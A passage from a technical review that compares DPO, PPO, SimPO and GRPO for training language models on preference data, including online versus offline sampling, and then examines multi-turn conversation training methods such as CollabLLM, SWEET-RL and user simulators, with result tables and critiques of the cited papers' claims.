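The gap was much wider on SafeRLHF, a set of over 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If both responses were safe, the researchers marked the more helpful one as chosen. Otherwise, they chose the safer one. They began with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Helpfulness in the table is a reward-model score relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

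| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | none | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| Alpaca | DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| Alpaca | PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| Alpaca, then SafeRLHF's safe responses | DPO | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Alpaca, then SafeRLHF's safe responses | PPO | +4.47 | 99.6% |

Xu and colleagues suspected that DPO did badly because the Alpaca model writes differently from the models behind the SafeRLHF pairs. Training Alpaca on the dataset's safe responses first raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points, which supports this, but DPO stayed far behind PPO. Another table in the paper shows a smaller gap, with DPO at 95.8% and PPO at 99.5%. Those DPO figures match a run with the extra training and a filtered dataset, and the PPO figures match the run from the plain Alpaca model, so the two runs differ in more than the method.

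PPO needed careful tuning. It scored higher with a batch size of 512 instead of 64, advantages normalised within each batch, and a reference model that slowly followed the model being trained. On HH-RLHF these changes only raised the score from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the simpler version beat DPO. The changes mattered far more on APPS, a set of programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems before PPO, 18.0% after the simpler version and 44.4% after the tuned one. The APPS reward came from running test cases, so these results provide no evidence about learned reward models.

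### Five datasets with TÜLU 2

The most even comparison is in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), who trained TÜLU 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, on five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO and the reward model used the same pairs, and PPO sampled responses only to the prompts in those pairs. The scores below are averages over six categories of benchmark, from factual knowledge to safety. The starting model scored 56.8.

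| Preference data | Pairs | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 60,908 | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 20,465 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 60,908 | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 60,908 | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in a paired test. Its largest leads were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The safety lead comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers often preferred unsafe replies. Training on that dataset lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was on average 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

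On HH-RLHF, PPO and DPO differed by only 0.1 in Ivison and colleagues' average score, although Xu and colleagues found a clear lead for PPO on the same dataset. The results may not conflict, because Ivison and colleagues' average includes mathematics, coding and factual questions, while Xu and colleagues measured how much judges liked the replies. On AlpacaEval 2, which also measures a judge's preferences, PPO led DPO by an average of 3.4 points across the five datasets.

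A difference of 0.7 is also close to the variation between repeated measurements. The paper reports the PPO set-up for UltraFeedback twice, with an average of 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a test of training speed. The choice of data mattered much more, with DPO-trained models averaging between 51.5 and 61.0 across 14 datasets.

PPO needed far more compute than DPO. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days on 256 Google TPUv3 chips, and fitting the reward model took about 10 hours. DPO took 9 hours on the same number of chips or half as many. Sampling responses took more than 95% of PPO's running time.

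The ranking was the same with Llama 3 8B. DPO raised its average from 61.3 to 64.1, and PPO raised it to 64.9, or to 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. These results contradict a sentence in the paper that describes DPO as the better method here.

### Changing the freshness of the data

These comparisons change both the loss and the freshness of the data. One way to separate the two is online preference optimisation, which runs DPO on new responses from the student, ranked by a reward model.

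*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares offline and online DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the model, the generator, writes several responses to each prompt. Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model, scores them, and DPO trains the model on the best and the worst. The researchers varied how often the generator receives the trained model's new weights. Training is fully online if the generator receives them at every step, and offline if it never does, so that every response comes from the starting model.

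They compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get that response's advantage. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give advantages of +0.4, 0 and −0.4.

For general instructions, the models trained for 1,500 steps on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, so that part used no learned reward model. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

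| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| DPO, offline | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| DPO, fully online | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, fully online | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

For this model, the freshness of the data mattered far more than the loss. Training DPO on fresh responses instead of offline ones raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 29.9 points and its Arena-Hard score by 12.2. Replacing online DPO with GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.9 points and raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.9. On MATH-500, online DPO and GRPO were within one standard error of each other, and both beat offline DPO by more than 4 points.

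Updating the generator to the latest weights every 100 steps was enough in mathematics, and the long interval also allows many processors to generate responses independently of training. With the reward model, updating every 100 steps made training unstable, and even updating every 10 steps eliminated most of the gain on Arena-Hard.

Training improved results on general instructions but also made responses longer, because Athene-RM-8B tends to give longer responses higher rewards. The researchers therefore chose checkpoints by reward divided by length. Online DPO on WildChat alone also lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Part of the rise on AlpacaEval 2 may therefore reflect similar preferences in the judge and the reward model.

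#### What "online" means in different papers

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) also compared two ways of running DPO, using Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one model on the original human-labelled pairs. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the starting model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. All other settings were identical, and GPT-4o preferred the second model's summaries. Swamy and colleagues call the second model's training online, but Lanchantin and colleagues would call it offline because all the training summaries came from the starting model.

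| Author of the responses | Source of the ranking | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | People or a judge | DPO in Xu and colleagues' and Ivison and colleagues' main comparisons |
| The starting student | Reward model | "Online" DPO in Swamy and colleagues, "offline" DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues |
| The current student | Reward model | Fully online DPO, GRPO, PPO |

Moving down one row helped in both studies, so a reward model's labels and an updated generator seem to give separate benefits. Xu and colleagues tested both steps in one experiment on SafeRLHF. After the extra training on safe responses, DPO on the original pairs gave 71.8% safe responses. DPO on pairs that the starting model wrote and a reward model ranked gave 86.7%, and a second round with the updated model gave 99.7%.

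Helpfulness, however, stayed near −3 through four rounds, while PPO starting from the plain Alpaca model reached +1.69. On HH-RLHF, this iterative form of DPO scored 0.678, nearly two-thirds of the way from DPO's 0.611 to PPO's 0.718. Fresh preference pairs therefore closed much, but not all, of the gap in these older experiments.

On the programming problems, iterative DPO did worse than no preference training. The 34-billion-parameter model fell from 38.6% to 34.2% on introductory APPS problems, where PPO reached 44.4% with the same test cases. But when all five of the model's attempts at a problem failed, the researchers took the chosen response from the dataset. Some pairs therefore contrasted the model's own code with code from the dataset, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fresh data.

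### When theory predicts no gap

In theory, training a separate reward model first should often make no difference. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a reward model that can represent exactly the same scores as the student's implicit reward. Fitting such a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to training a student with DPO. Since a student is already optimal for its own implicit reward, the reinforcement-learning stage then produces the same model as DPO. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO should also reach the same optimal model as reinforcement learning under mild conditions.

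The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a student that can represent the best solution. It does not require a minimum number of pairs or good coverage of the possible responses. Sampling new responses adds no information about people's preferences, because their scores come from a reward model fitted to the old pairs.

The result applies only partly to SimPO. SimPO's division by length matches the entropy objective described earlier only when all responses to a prompt are equally long, and that objective has no equivalent of SimPO's target margin.

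Xu and colleagues prove that every solution PPO can find also minimises DPO's loss, but that some solutions that minimise DPO's loss can't be found by PPO. In their example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. In the only preference pair, A is preferred to B. DPO's loss is at its minimum once B has probability zero, even if the trained model then produces C 90% of the time. The KL-penalised objective that PPO optimises requires C's probability to stay at zero.

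This example depends on the reference model giving C a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does. If the probability were 0.001, reinforcement learning could also produce C 90% of the time and A 10%. The reward model would have to score C above A by $8.4\beta$, or 0.84 with $\beta=0.1$. A reward model with that error fits the single pair as well as any other reward model, so the example is compatible with the equivalence.

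PPO and DPO still differ in how easily the failure happens. With PPO, the reward model has to overrate C by a wide margin. With DPO, C can gain probability as a side effect of lowering B. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised one response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response appeared in no pair. SimPO's loss would also allow this, because it too depends only on the two responses in the pair.

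### Explanations of the measured gap

Since a gap appears in practice, at least one of the theory's conditions must fail. We can use the experiments above to check the main explanations.

**Unlabelled prompts.** A reward model can score responses to unlabelled prompts, which DPO cannot use without one. But PPO had no extra prompts in Ivison and colleagues' main comparison, so this advantage cannot explain its lead there. When they replaced some UltraFeedback prompts with extra mathematics and coding prompts, the average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for summarisation and saw almost no improvement.

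Extra prompts helped when they matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, TÜLU 2's score on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. The best result with UltraFeedback's own prompts was 58%. Smaller reward models were less able to use prompts unlike those in their training data.

Fresh batches can expose the student's current errors. Suppose that during training a student starts to open every answer with a long apology. Old pairs contain no such answers, so the preference loss doesn't directly discourage the habit. A fresh batch does contain them, and the reward model can give them low scores. Lanchantin and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, because their offline and online runs used the same starting model and reward model.

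A test of PPO's speed provides weaker support. Ivison and colleagues sampled responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, so the student had already changed by the time it trained on the later responses. This cut the running time from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. The 0.6-point drop could be noise, since it is close to the 0.5-point difference between the two scores reported for the standard set-up.

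Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, since they add no information and one could in principle compute the best student from the reward model without sampling. In practice, this would require scoring every possible response. They also considered whether redundant samples might make a good student easier to find, but the extra prompts did not help, which they took as evidence against the idea. However, adding prompts is different from updating the generator, which was the change that mattered for Lanchantin and colleagues.

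PPO measures the student's KL divergence from the reference model on the student's own responses, whereas DPO compares the two models only on the responses in its pairs. Xu and colleagues argue that this protects PPO from drifting towards responses that the data don't cover. But their results suggest that this wasn't the main reason for PPO's lead on HH-RLHF, because PPO still scored 0.705 without a KL penalty, far above DPO's best score. Swamy and colleagues also found a gap between the two versions of DPO when both had the same form of regularisation.

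Reinforcement learning still needs varied preference pairs. When Xu and colleagues used only one part of HH-RLHF, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. The starting model scored 0.532, so PPO lost about 60% of its gain and DPO about 85%. The reward model seems to have helped PPO make better use of the narrow data, but it could not make up for the missing comparisons.

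Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that **judging may be easier to learn than writing**. Many writing tasks may have a simple rule for recognising a good response, even though producing one is hard. A reward model can learn this rule from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among students that are optimal for such a rule, while DPO searches among all students.

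They support this by comparing three kinds of reward model of the same size, fitted to the same pairs. An ordinary reward model, with a layer that outputs a single number, ranked held-out pairs most accurately. One that used the sum of a language model's log-probabilities was less accurate, and one that used DPO's log-ratio to a reference model was the least accurate. The order was the same when they used each reward model to pick the best of many new summaries. An ordinary reward model much smaller than the student also chose summaries about as well as one of the student's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

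The results are different for mathematics. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same UltraFeedback pairs. When each one picked the best of 16 answers from TÜLU 2, accuracy on GSM8K was 60.5% with the smaller reward model and 67.0% with the larger. After PPO, the trained policies scored 53% and 58%, respectively. The larger model's advantage suggests that judging solutions is not easy to learn. Across all the benchmarks, however, it raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

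The explanation also leaves out part of the effect. In Lanchantin and colleagues' study, offline DPO trained on a reward model's rankings, so it could already benefit from any simple rule that model had learned, yet it performed far worse than the online runs. The ease of learning a reward model may explain why its labels are useful, but the model being trained apparently also has to keep generating new responses for the reward model to score.

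### SimPO and other losses without a reference model

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of published results, compares PPO with DPO, SimPO and two related losses. It recommends SimPO as the default for teams with moderate computing power and reasonable preference data. It recommends PPO when the preference pairs cover too few kinds of response or the model has to explore beyond them, provided the team can afford four to eight times the training cost.

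This advice makes sense on cost, but the evidence on quality is weaker than the review suggests. The review says SimPO consistently outperforms DPO, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found little difference between them after tuning. It also cites Ivison and colleagues as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. But in their results, UltraFeedback was the best dataset, and PPO's lead over DPO on it was tied for the largest.

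Swamy and colleagues' reward models provide some indirect evidence in SimPO's favour. The one based on summed log-probabilities is in effect DPO without the reference model, and it ranked held-out pairs better than DPO did. But SimPO averages log-probabilities instead of summing them, and Meng and colleagues found that more accurate ranking did not always lead to better writing.

It is also uncertain whether SimPO would benefit from fresh pairs as much as DPO did. Lanchantin and colleagues found GRPO less stable when they divided its loss by response length, and suspected that this biases training towards short responses. SimPO also divides by length, though for both responses in a pair. Çağatan and Akgün found an online relative of SimPO harder to stabilise than training with a KL penalty. Anyone who trains SimPO online should therefore record response length from the start.

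Fresh pairs might also reduce how much probability the chosen responses lose during training. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, adding an imitation term to DPO did not help, which they attribute to the chosen responses losing little probability without it. This is less certain to apply to the BabyLM baseline, because the teacher writes the chosen responses, the student writes only the rejected ones, and the generator is updated only once per round.

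It is unconfirmed whether any 2026 experiment has trained SimPO and PPO on the same labelled pairs, or given both methods the same reward model and fresh samples.

### What open training pipelines use

Many open models of 2023 and 2024, including Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and the original TÜLU 2, used offline DPO because it took little compute and was easy to run. In mid-2025, Lanchantin and colleagues described GRPO as widely used, which they attributed to its success in training models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1. *Tulu 3* (2024), a successor to TÜLU 2 whose data and training recipe are public, also applied online reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers.

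A program that checks answers needs no preference labels and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. It works for mathematics and code, but not for most conversation or creative writing, where training still needs a reward model or a judge. The success of GRPO on mathematics is therefore poor evidence that a student will learn better conversation from a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train one model on both kinds of task at once. It kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics, with a score of 57.3 on MATH-500, and did better on general instructions than the model trained on WildChat alone, with a score of 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

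### Counting pairs, prompts and samples

Two methods can have the same number of labelled pairs and still use very different amounts of data, as in the TÜLU 2 runs on UltraFeedback.

| Quantity | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 60,908 | 60,908, for the reward model |
| Prompts without labels | 0 | 0 |
| New responses from the student | 0 | 60,908 |
| Passes over the data by the student | 3 | 1 |
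| Responses the student trains on, with repeats | 365,448 | 60,908 |

DPO's student trained on six times as many responses as PPO's, but PPO took far longer because its student had to generate the responses it trained on. Reporting only "60,000 examples" for both methods hides these differences, so a comparison needs separate counts of the responses trained on and the responses generated.

The count of labelled pairs should include every pair with a preference from people or a judge, wherever it is used. This includes pairs used to fit a reward model, even one downloaded from elsewhere. Lanchantin and colleagues labelled no new pairs, but their runs depended on all the comparisons used to train Athene-RM-8B. A pair counts once however many times the student trains on it, and the number of passes should be reported separately.

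**Unlabelled prompts** are those that appear in no labelled pair. Reusing prompts from the preference data in PPO adds none. The 1,000 distinct WildChat prompts were used about 47,000 times in total over the full run, since the model went through the whole set roughly every 32 steps.

The count of **generated samples** should include responses that are not used in the loss. Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries per prompt and trained on two, so the count is 25 per prompt. The WildChat runs needed at least 94,000 responses over 1,500 steps, because every pair requires two. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped a prompt when all the responses were correct or all were wrong, but those responses took as much compute to generate as the others.

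If a reward model is trained on 60,908 labelled pairs and then ranks a million responses, the experiment still contains 60,908 labelled comparisons, because the model's scores add no new labels. Each score from a prompted judge, however, should count as a new judgment, because it draws on the judge's own knowledge.

A fair test depends on which of these quantities the researchers hold constant. Giving each method the same number of labelled pairs shows which makes better use of scarce labels, even if one generates far more text. Comparing the training methods themselves requires giving both the same reward model and fresh samples. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new way to train a model from a reward model's scores, acknowledges that its comparison with DPO does not give both methods equal information, because DPO uses no explicit reward model. The fairer comparison is with PPO, using the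 same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses.

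## Preference objectives as baselines in multi-turn conversation

In a conversation, a reply can be worth more or less than it seems, because its effect may appear only several turns later. The student model's replies also become part of the history it responds to next. This may be one reason ContingentChat's students, which were trained on single replies, did badly in longer conversations.

### A preference pair inside a conversation

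Suppose a user asks the student to write a speech for her sister's wedding. The student can write a full speech at once, or first ask how long it should be and whether to include a story. A judge who sees only this turn will probably prefer the full speech.

Both conversations then run for two more turns. In the first, the user asks for a shorter version of the finished speech, then points out that it leaves out how her sister taught her to swim. The final version scores 0.5. In the other, she answers the student's question in her second message and corrects a name in her third. That speech scores 0.8.

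The pair for the first turn therefore has the question as the chosen response and the full speech as the rejected one. SimPO or DPO can train on it like any other pair, with the history up to that turn as the prompt. The later turns affect only the label. To build a pair for the second turn, one adds the question and the user's answer to the history, samples two drafts from the student and continues each conversation to its end. Credit assignment means working out how much each reply contributed to the result.

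Recorded conversations are easier to obtain, but they cause a problem that single-turn training doesn't have. Suppose the second conversation comes from a log in which a stronger model wrote the replies. That model wrote a good speech in the second turn, so a pair for the third turn teaches the student to correct a name in it. In use, the student writes the speech itself and might leave out the swimming story. When the user complains, the student has to answer a kind of complaint that isn't in its training data. Sampling fresh replies for the third turn doesn't solve this if the first two turns still come from the log.

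### Scoring a reply by simulating what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating the conversation that follows it. They use a user simulator, a language model prompted to play the user. The simulator knows the user's goal, such as the article the user has in mind, but its prompt tells it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. A reply's score is the expected reward of the whole conversation:

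$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j\mid h_j,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h_j,m_j,f\mid g)\big],\qquad R=S-\min(\lambda n,1)+J$$

Here $m_j$ is the reply at turn $j$, $h_j$ is the history before it, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. $S$ measures how well the final result matches the goal, $n$ counts the tokens that the user reads and writes, and $J$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation is. The reward combines fixed measures with judged scores and does not use a learned reward model.

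With $\lambda=0.0005$, the value for coding, a 1,200-token conversation that ends in correct code and gets a rating of 0.7 has a reward of $1-0.6+0.7=1.1$. With wrong code, the reward would be 0.1. Wu and colleagues average three continuations of up to two turns each, so one continuation that succeeds instead of failing raises a reply's score by 0.33. In their coding data, chosen replies scored only 0.29 more than rejected ones on average (0.49 against 0.21), so in some pairs the chosen reply probably ranked higher because of a lucky continuation.

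Llama 3.1 8B was trained in four ways: supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO, PPO and online DPO. The first two used offline data, in which GPT-4o wrote the candidate replies and GPT-4o-mini played the user, with roughly 2,300 to 2,600 turns for each of three tasks. Supervised fine-tuning imitated the best replies, while offline DPO trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring ones. PPO then continued from the supervised model and online DPO from the offline DPO model, both using new simulations to score replies during training.

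The tasks are editing a document, writing code and solving a mathematics problem. BLEU measures how much the word sequences in the finished document overlap with those in the original article. All figures are on a 0 to 100 scale, and the last column averages the interactivity ratings for the three tasks.

| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (pass rate) | Mathematics (accuracy) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
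| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 37.3 |
| Same, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 47.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 56.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 56.9 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 59.6 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 68.0 |

PPO did best on documents and code, and online DPO did best on mathematics. None of these leads is strong evidence that one loss is better than another. The 3.5-point gap in mathematics is 7 of 200 problems, and the document test has only 100 articles. PPO and online DPO also had different starting points and training lengths. Online DPO beat its offline version on all three tasks, but by no more than a point, and it had trained for longer. Its large lead in interactivity is less surprising because a similar rating was part of the reward.

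DPO was one of CollabLLM's own variants, and the baselines were the untrained model and the prompted one. The method suits DPO because ranking replies by their simulated score directly produces the preference pairs DPO needs. Wu and colleagues did not test SimPO. Their strongest evidence for looking ahead to later turns comes from a separate test on documents, where the same reward worked less well when applied only to the immediate reply.

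The benefit also appeared in a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, where CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. The participants did not compare PPO with DPO.

After online DPO on the coding task, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions in another test, up from 16.3%. But it also asked more unnecessary questions, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%.

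### Credit for individual turns

Simulation takes a lot of compute, because the student must generate up to six more replies to score one. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead train a critic in *SWEET-RL*, a network that estimates how much each reply helps. In their main task, the student has up to ten rounds to work out what a Python function should do and then write it. Llama 3.1 70B plays the user and can see the reference code. The student gets a reward of 1 if its function passes ten hidden tests, and 0 otherwise.

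The multi-turn DPO baseline pairs two complete conversations about the same task and labels the one with the higher reward as preferred. Training then raises the probability of the student's replies throughout the preferred conversation. If the student asked a pointless question in that conversation but still wrote correct code, the question becomes more likely too.

SWEET-RL's critic scores a reply $m_t$ by

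$$A(h_t,m_t,c)=\frac{1}{|m_t|}\log\frac{\pi_\psi(m_t\mid h_t,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m_t\mid h_t,c)}$$

where $\pi_\psi$ is the critic and $c$ is the reference solution, which the student never sees. The critic learns from the same kind of conversation pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of its scores. Suppose it gives the replies in a successful conversation 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5, and those in a failed one 0.1, 0.2 and −0.4. The sums are 0.8 and −0.1, so with a scale of 1 the predicted preference for the successful conversation is 71%. The labels identify only the better conversation, but over thousands of pairs the critic can learn which replies tend to lead to success.

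The student then samples 16 replies at each turn of the recorded conversations. The program takes a chosen reply from the half the critic ranks higher and a rejected reply from the lower half. The student trains on this pair with ordinary DPO.

| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | Tasks solved | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 34.2% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% | 40.9% |
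| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 48.0% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 56.8% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% | 44.0% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without division by length | 3.6% | 4.2% |

SWEET-RL solved 60 more of the 1,000 test tasks than multi-turn DPO. With a 70-billion-parameter student and the same recorded conversations, its lead was 3.8 points. But assigning credit by turn was not enough on its own, as a critic that couldn't see the reference solution did worse than multi-turn DPO. SWEET-RL also needs enough data to train a good critic, and it was behind multi-turn DPO when both had only 3,000 training samples.

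Both methods train the student with a DPO loss and differ mainly in their data. Multi-turn DPO compares whole conversations, while its rival compares single replies, using newly sampled candidates labeled by a better-informed critic. Zhou and colleagues chose multi-turn DPO because it had worked well in recent studies and needs no critic. They left out PPO because it needs new conversations, which are expensive to collect with real people. But their users were simulated, so a PPO run would have been feasible.

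SimPO itself was not tested, but the critic's per-token average resembles SimPO's reward with the reference model put back. Without the division by length, the student's replies became shorter until training collapsed. In a multi-turn version of SimPO, it would also matter whether the average is taken over the whole conversation or within each reply. Suppose the student asks a 10-token question and then writes 190 tokens of code. An average over all 200 tokens gives the question only 5% of the weight, even if it was the decisive step. Averaging within each reply and then adding the averages, as the critic does, gives both replies equal weight.

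### Recorded histories and simulated users

SWEET-RL still trains on recorded histories. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), an earlier paper on training models for conversation, identified this as a weakness. It proposes repeatedly generating new conversations with the current model and compares this approach with multi-turn DPO.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, analyse how the mismatch grows. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the average distance at turn $t$ between the student's reply probabilities and those of the model that produced the recordings. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the histories that the two models reach. Each turn can carry over the old mismatch and add a new one, so $\Delta_{t+1}\le\Delta_t+\varepsilon_t$. If a turn's reward is never larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the difference in total expected reward over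 $H$ turns satisfies

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{data}})|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

An early deviation counts more because it affects every later turn. If $\varepsilon$ is the same at every turn, the sum is $6\varepsilon$ for three turns, $28\varepsilon$ for seven and $105\varepsilon$ for fourteen. Wang and colleagues conclude that errors from static histories grow quadratically with the number of turns.

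The proof gives only an upper limit on the difference between two models, in either direction, so a student that deviates from the recordings may also do better. The quadratic growth also depends on having a reward at every turn, but in the experiments only the final result earned a reward. In that case, the same steps give a limit of $R_{\max}\sum_i\varepsilon_i$, which is $7\varepsilon$ for seven turns and grows only linearly. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much static histories hurt performance.

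The same reasoning applies to an inaccurate user simulator, with $\varepsilon_t$ replaced by the distance between simulated and real users' messages. If the student proposes a bad edit, a real user would probably reject it, but a prompted simulator might praise it. The student then gets no practice repairing its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose Calibrated Interactive RL, which fine-tunes the simulator before training the student against it. They tested it with Gemma 3 4B on document editing and mathematics, using GRPO and conversations of up to seven rounds. Their "static" version also uses GRPO, but with recorded conversation histories. The figures below are means and standard deviations over three runs.

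| Training | Documents (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| CollabLLM with offline DPO | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 82.3 ± 1.9 |
| GRPO, static histories | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| GRPO, prompted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| GRPO, fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

Training against the prompted simulator improved mathematics but lowered the document score well below the untrained model's. The average length of document conversations also grew with training, from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. The document results contradict the paper's general claim that interactive training beats static histories.

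The static and prompted-simulator runs differ in the user model as well as the source of the history, though. Qwen3-235B played the user in the recordings, while the prompted simulator was the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The run with the fine-tuned simulator is a closer match to the static run, because that simulator had learned to imitate Qwen3-235B's messages. It beat the static run by 6.5 points in mathematics, or 13 of 200 problems, but its lead of 0.8 on document editing is within the variation between runs. Self-generated histories therefore seem to help in mathematics, but the evidence for document editing is weak.

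Wang and colleagues describe the simulator's fine-tuning as alignment with human behaviour, but the user messages it learned from came from Qwen3-235B. The same model also played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers, so their claim that these tests are independent of the training simulator is hard to accept. The results show that training with a simulator close to the one in the test helps, but it remains open whether the student would also do better with people.

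Wang and colleagues used CollabLLM, which they treat as the best static method, as their preference baseline. They did not test SimPO, and they reproduced only the offline DPO version of CollabLLM, although Wu and colleagues had got better results with online DPO. Calibrated Interactive RL differs from this baseline in its loss, reward and conversation histories, so its 9.2-point lead in mathematics is not evidence against preference losses.

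Other work supports the concern about prompted simulators. In a coding example from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), the assistant solved the task when GPT-4o played the user and made simple, direct requests, but failed when a model trained to write like a user expressed the same request less directly. According to *UserRL* (2025), stronger simulators such as GPT-4o make training easier, but the open model Qwen3-32B is cheaper and also transfers.

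*MIMESIS* (2026) also trains the student against a learned simulator, using GRPO with the simulator frozen. It keeps the user's messages in the history but excludes them from the student's loss. The student didn't write these messages, so a multi-turn SimPO baseline should also leave them out of the average log-probability.

### Comparisons on the same dialogue data

*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) compares SimPO with DPO, IPO, ORPO and KTO in emotional-support conversations. All but KTO trained on the same preference pairs. KTO rates each response separately, so it used the same responses split into single examples. The general training settings were the same as for DPO, and only the settings specific to each loss were adjusted. All the losses worked, and some did better than DPO. The comparison changes little besides the loss,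 but it doesn't include reinforcement learning with a reward model.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) tests a method that learns directly from preferences between conversations. In simulated lessons between a teacher and a learner, this method beat a multi-turn version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It uses policy gradients, which makes it closer to PPO than to SimPO, but the result is still a reason to doubt that longer conversations automatically favour a reward model.

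### Learning from the user's next message

Every method so far needs a score or a preference. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use only what the user writes next. Their method runs the model's reply through the same model twice, once with the original history and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt. If the reply's $i$-th token has probability $p_i$ in the first run and $q_i$ in the second, its advantage is

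$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. When the complaint is added to the model's context, "YES" remains probable but the words after it do not. If the probability of the token after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its advantage is −2.3, and the update makes that token less likely in similar contexts. An unrelated follow-up hardly changes the probabilities, so it has little effect.

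This is a form of self-distillation, because the model with the follow-up in its context is the teacher for the same model without it. The method needs no reward model, preference pair or second reply.

The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of user feedback. These conversations contain about 50,000 replies with follow-ups. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies, so the data were off-policy. IFEval, in the table, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

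| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
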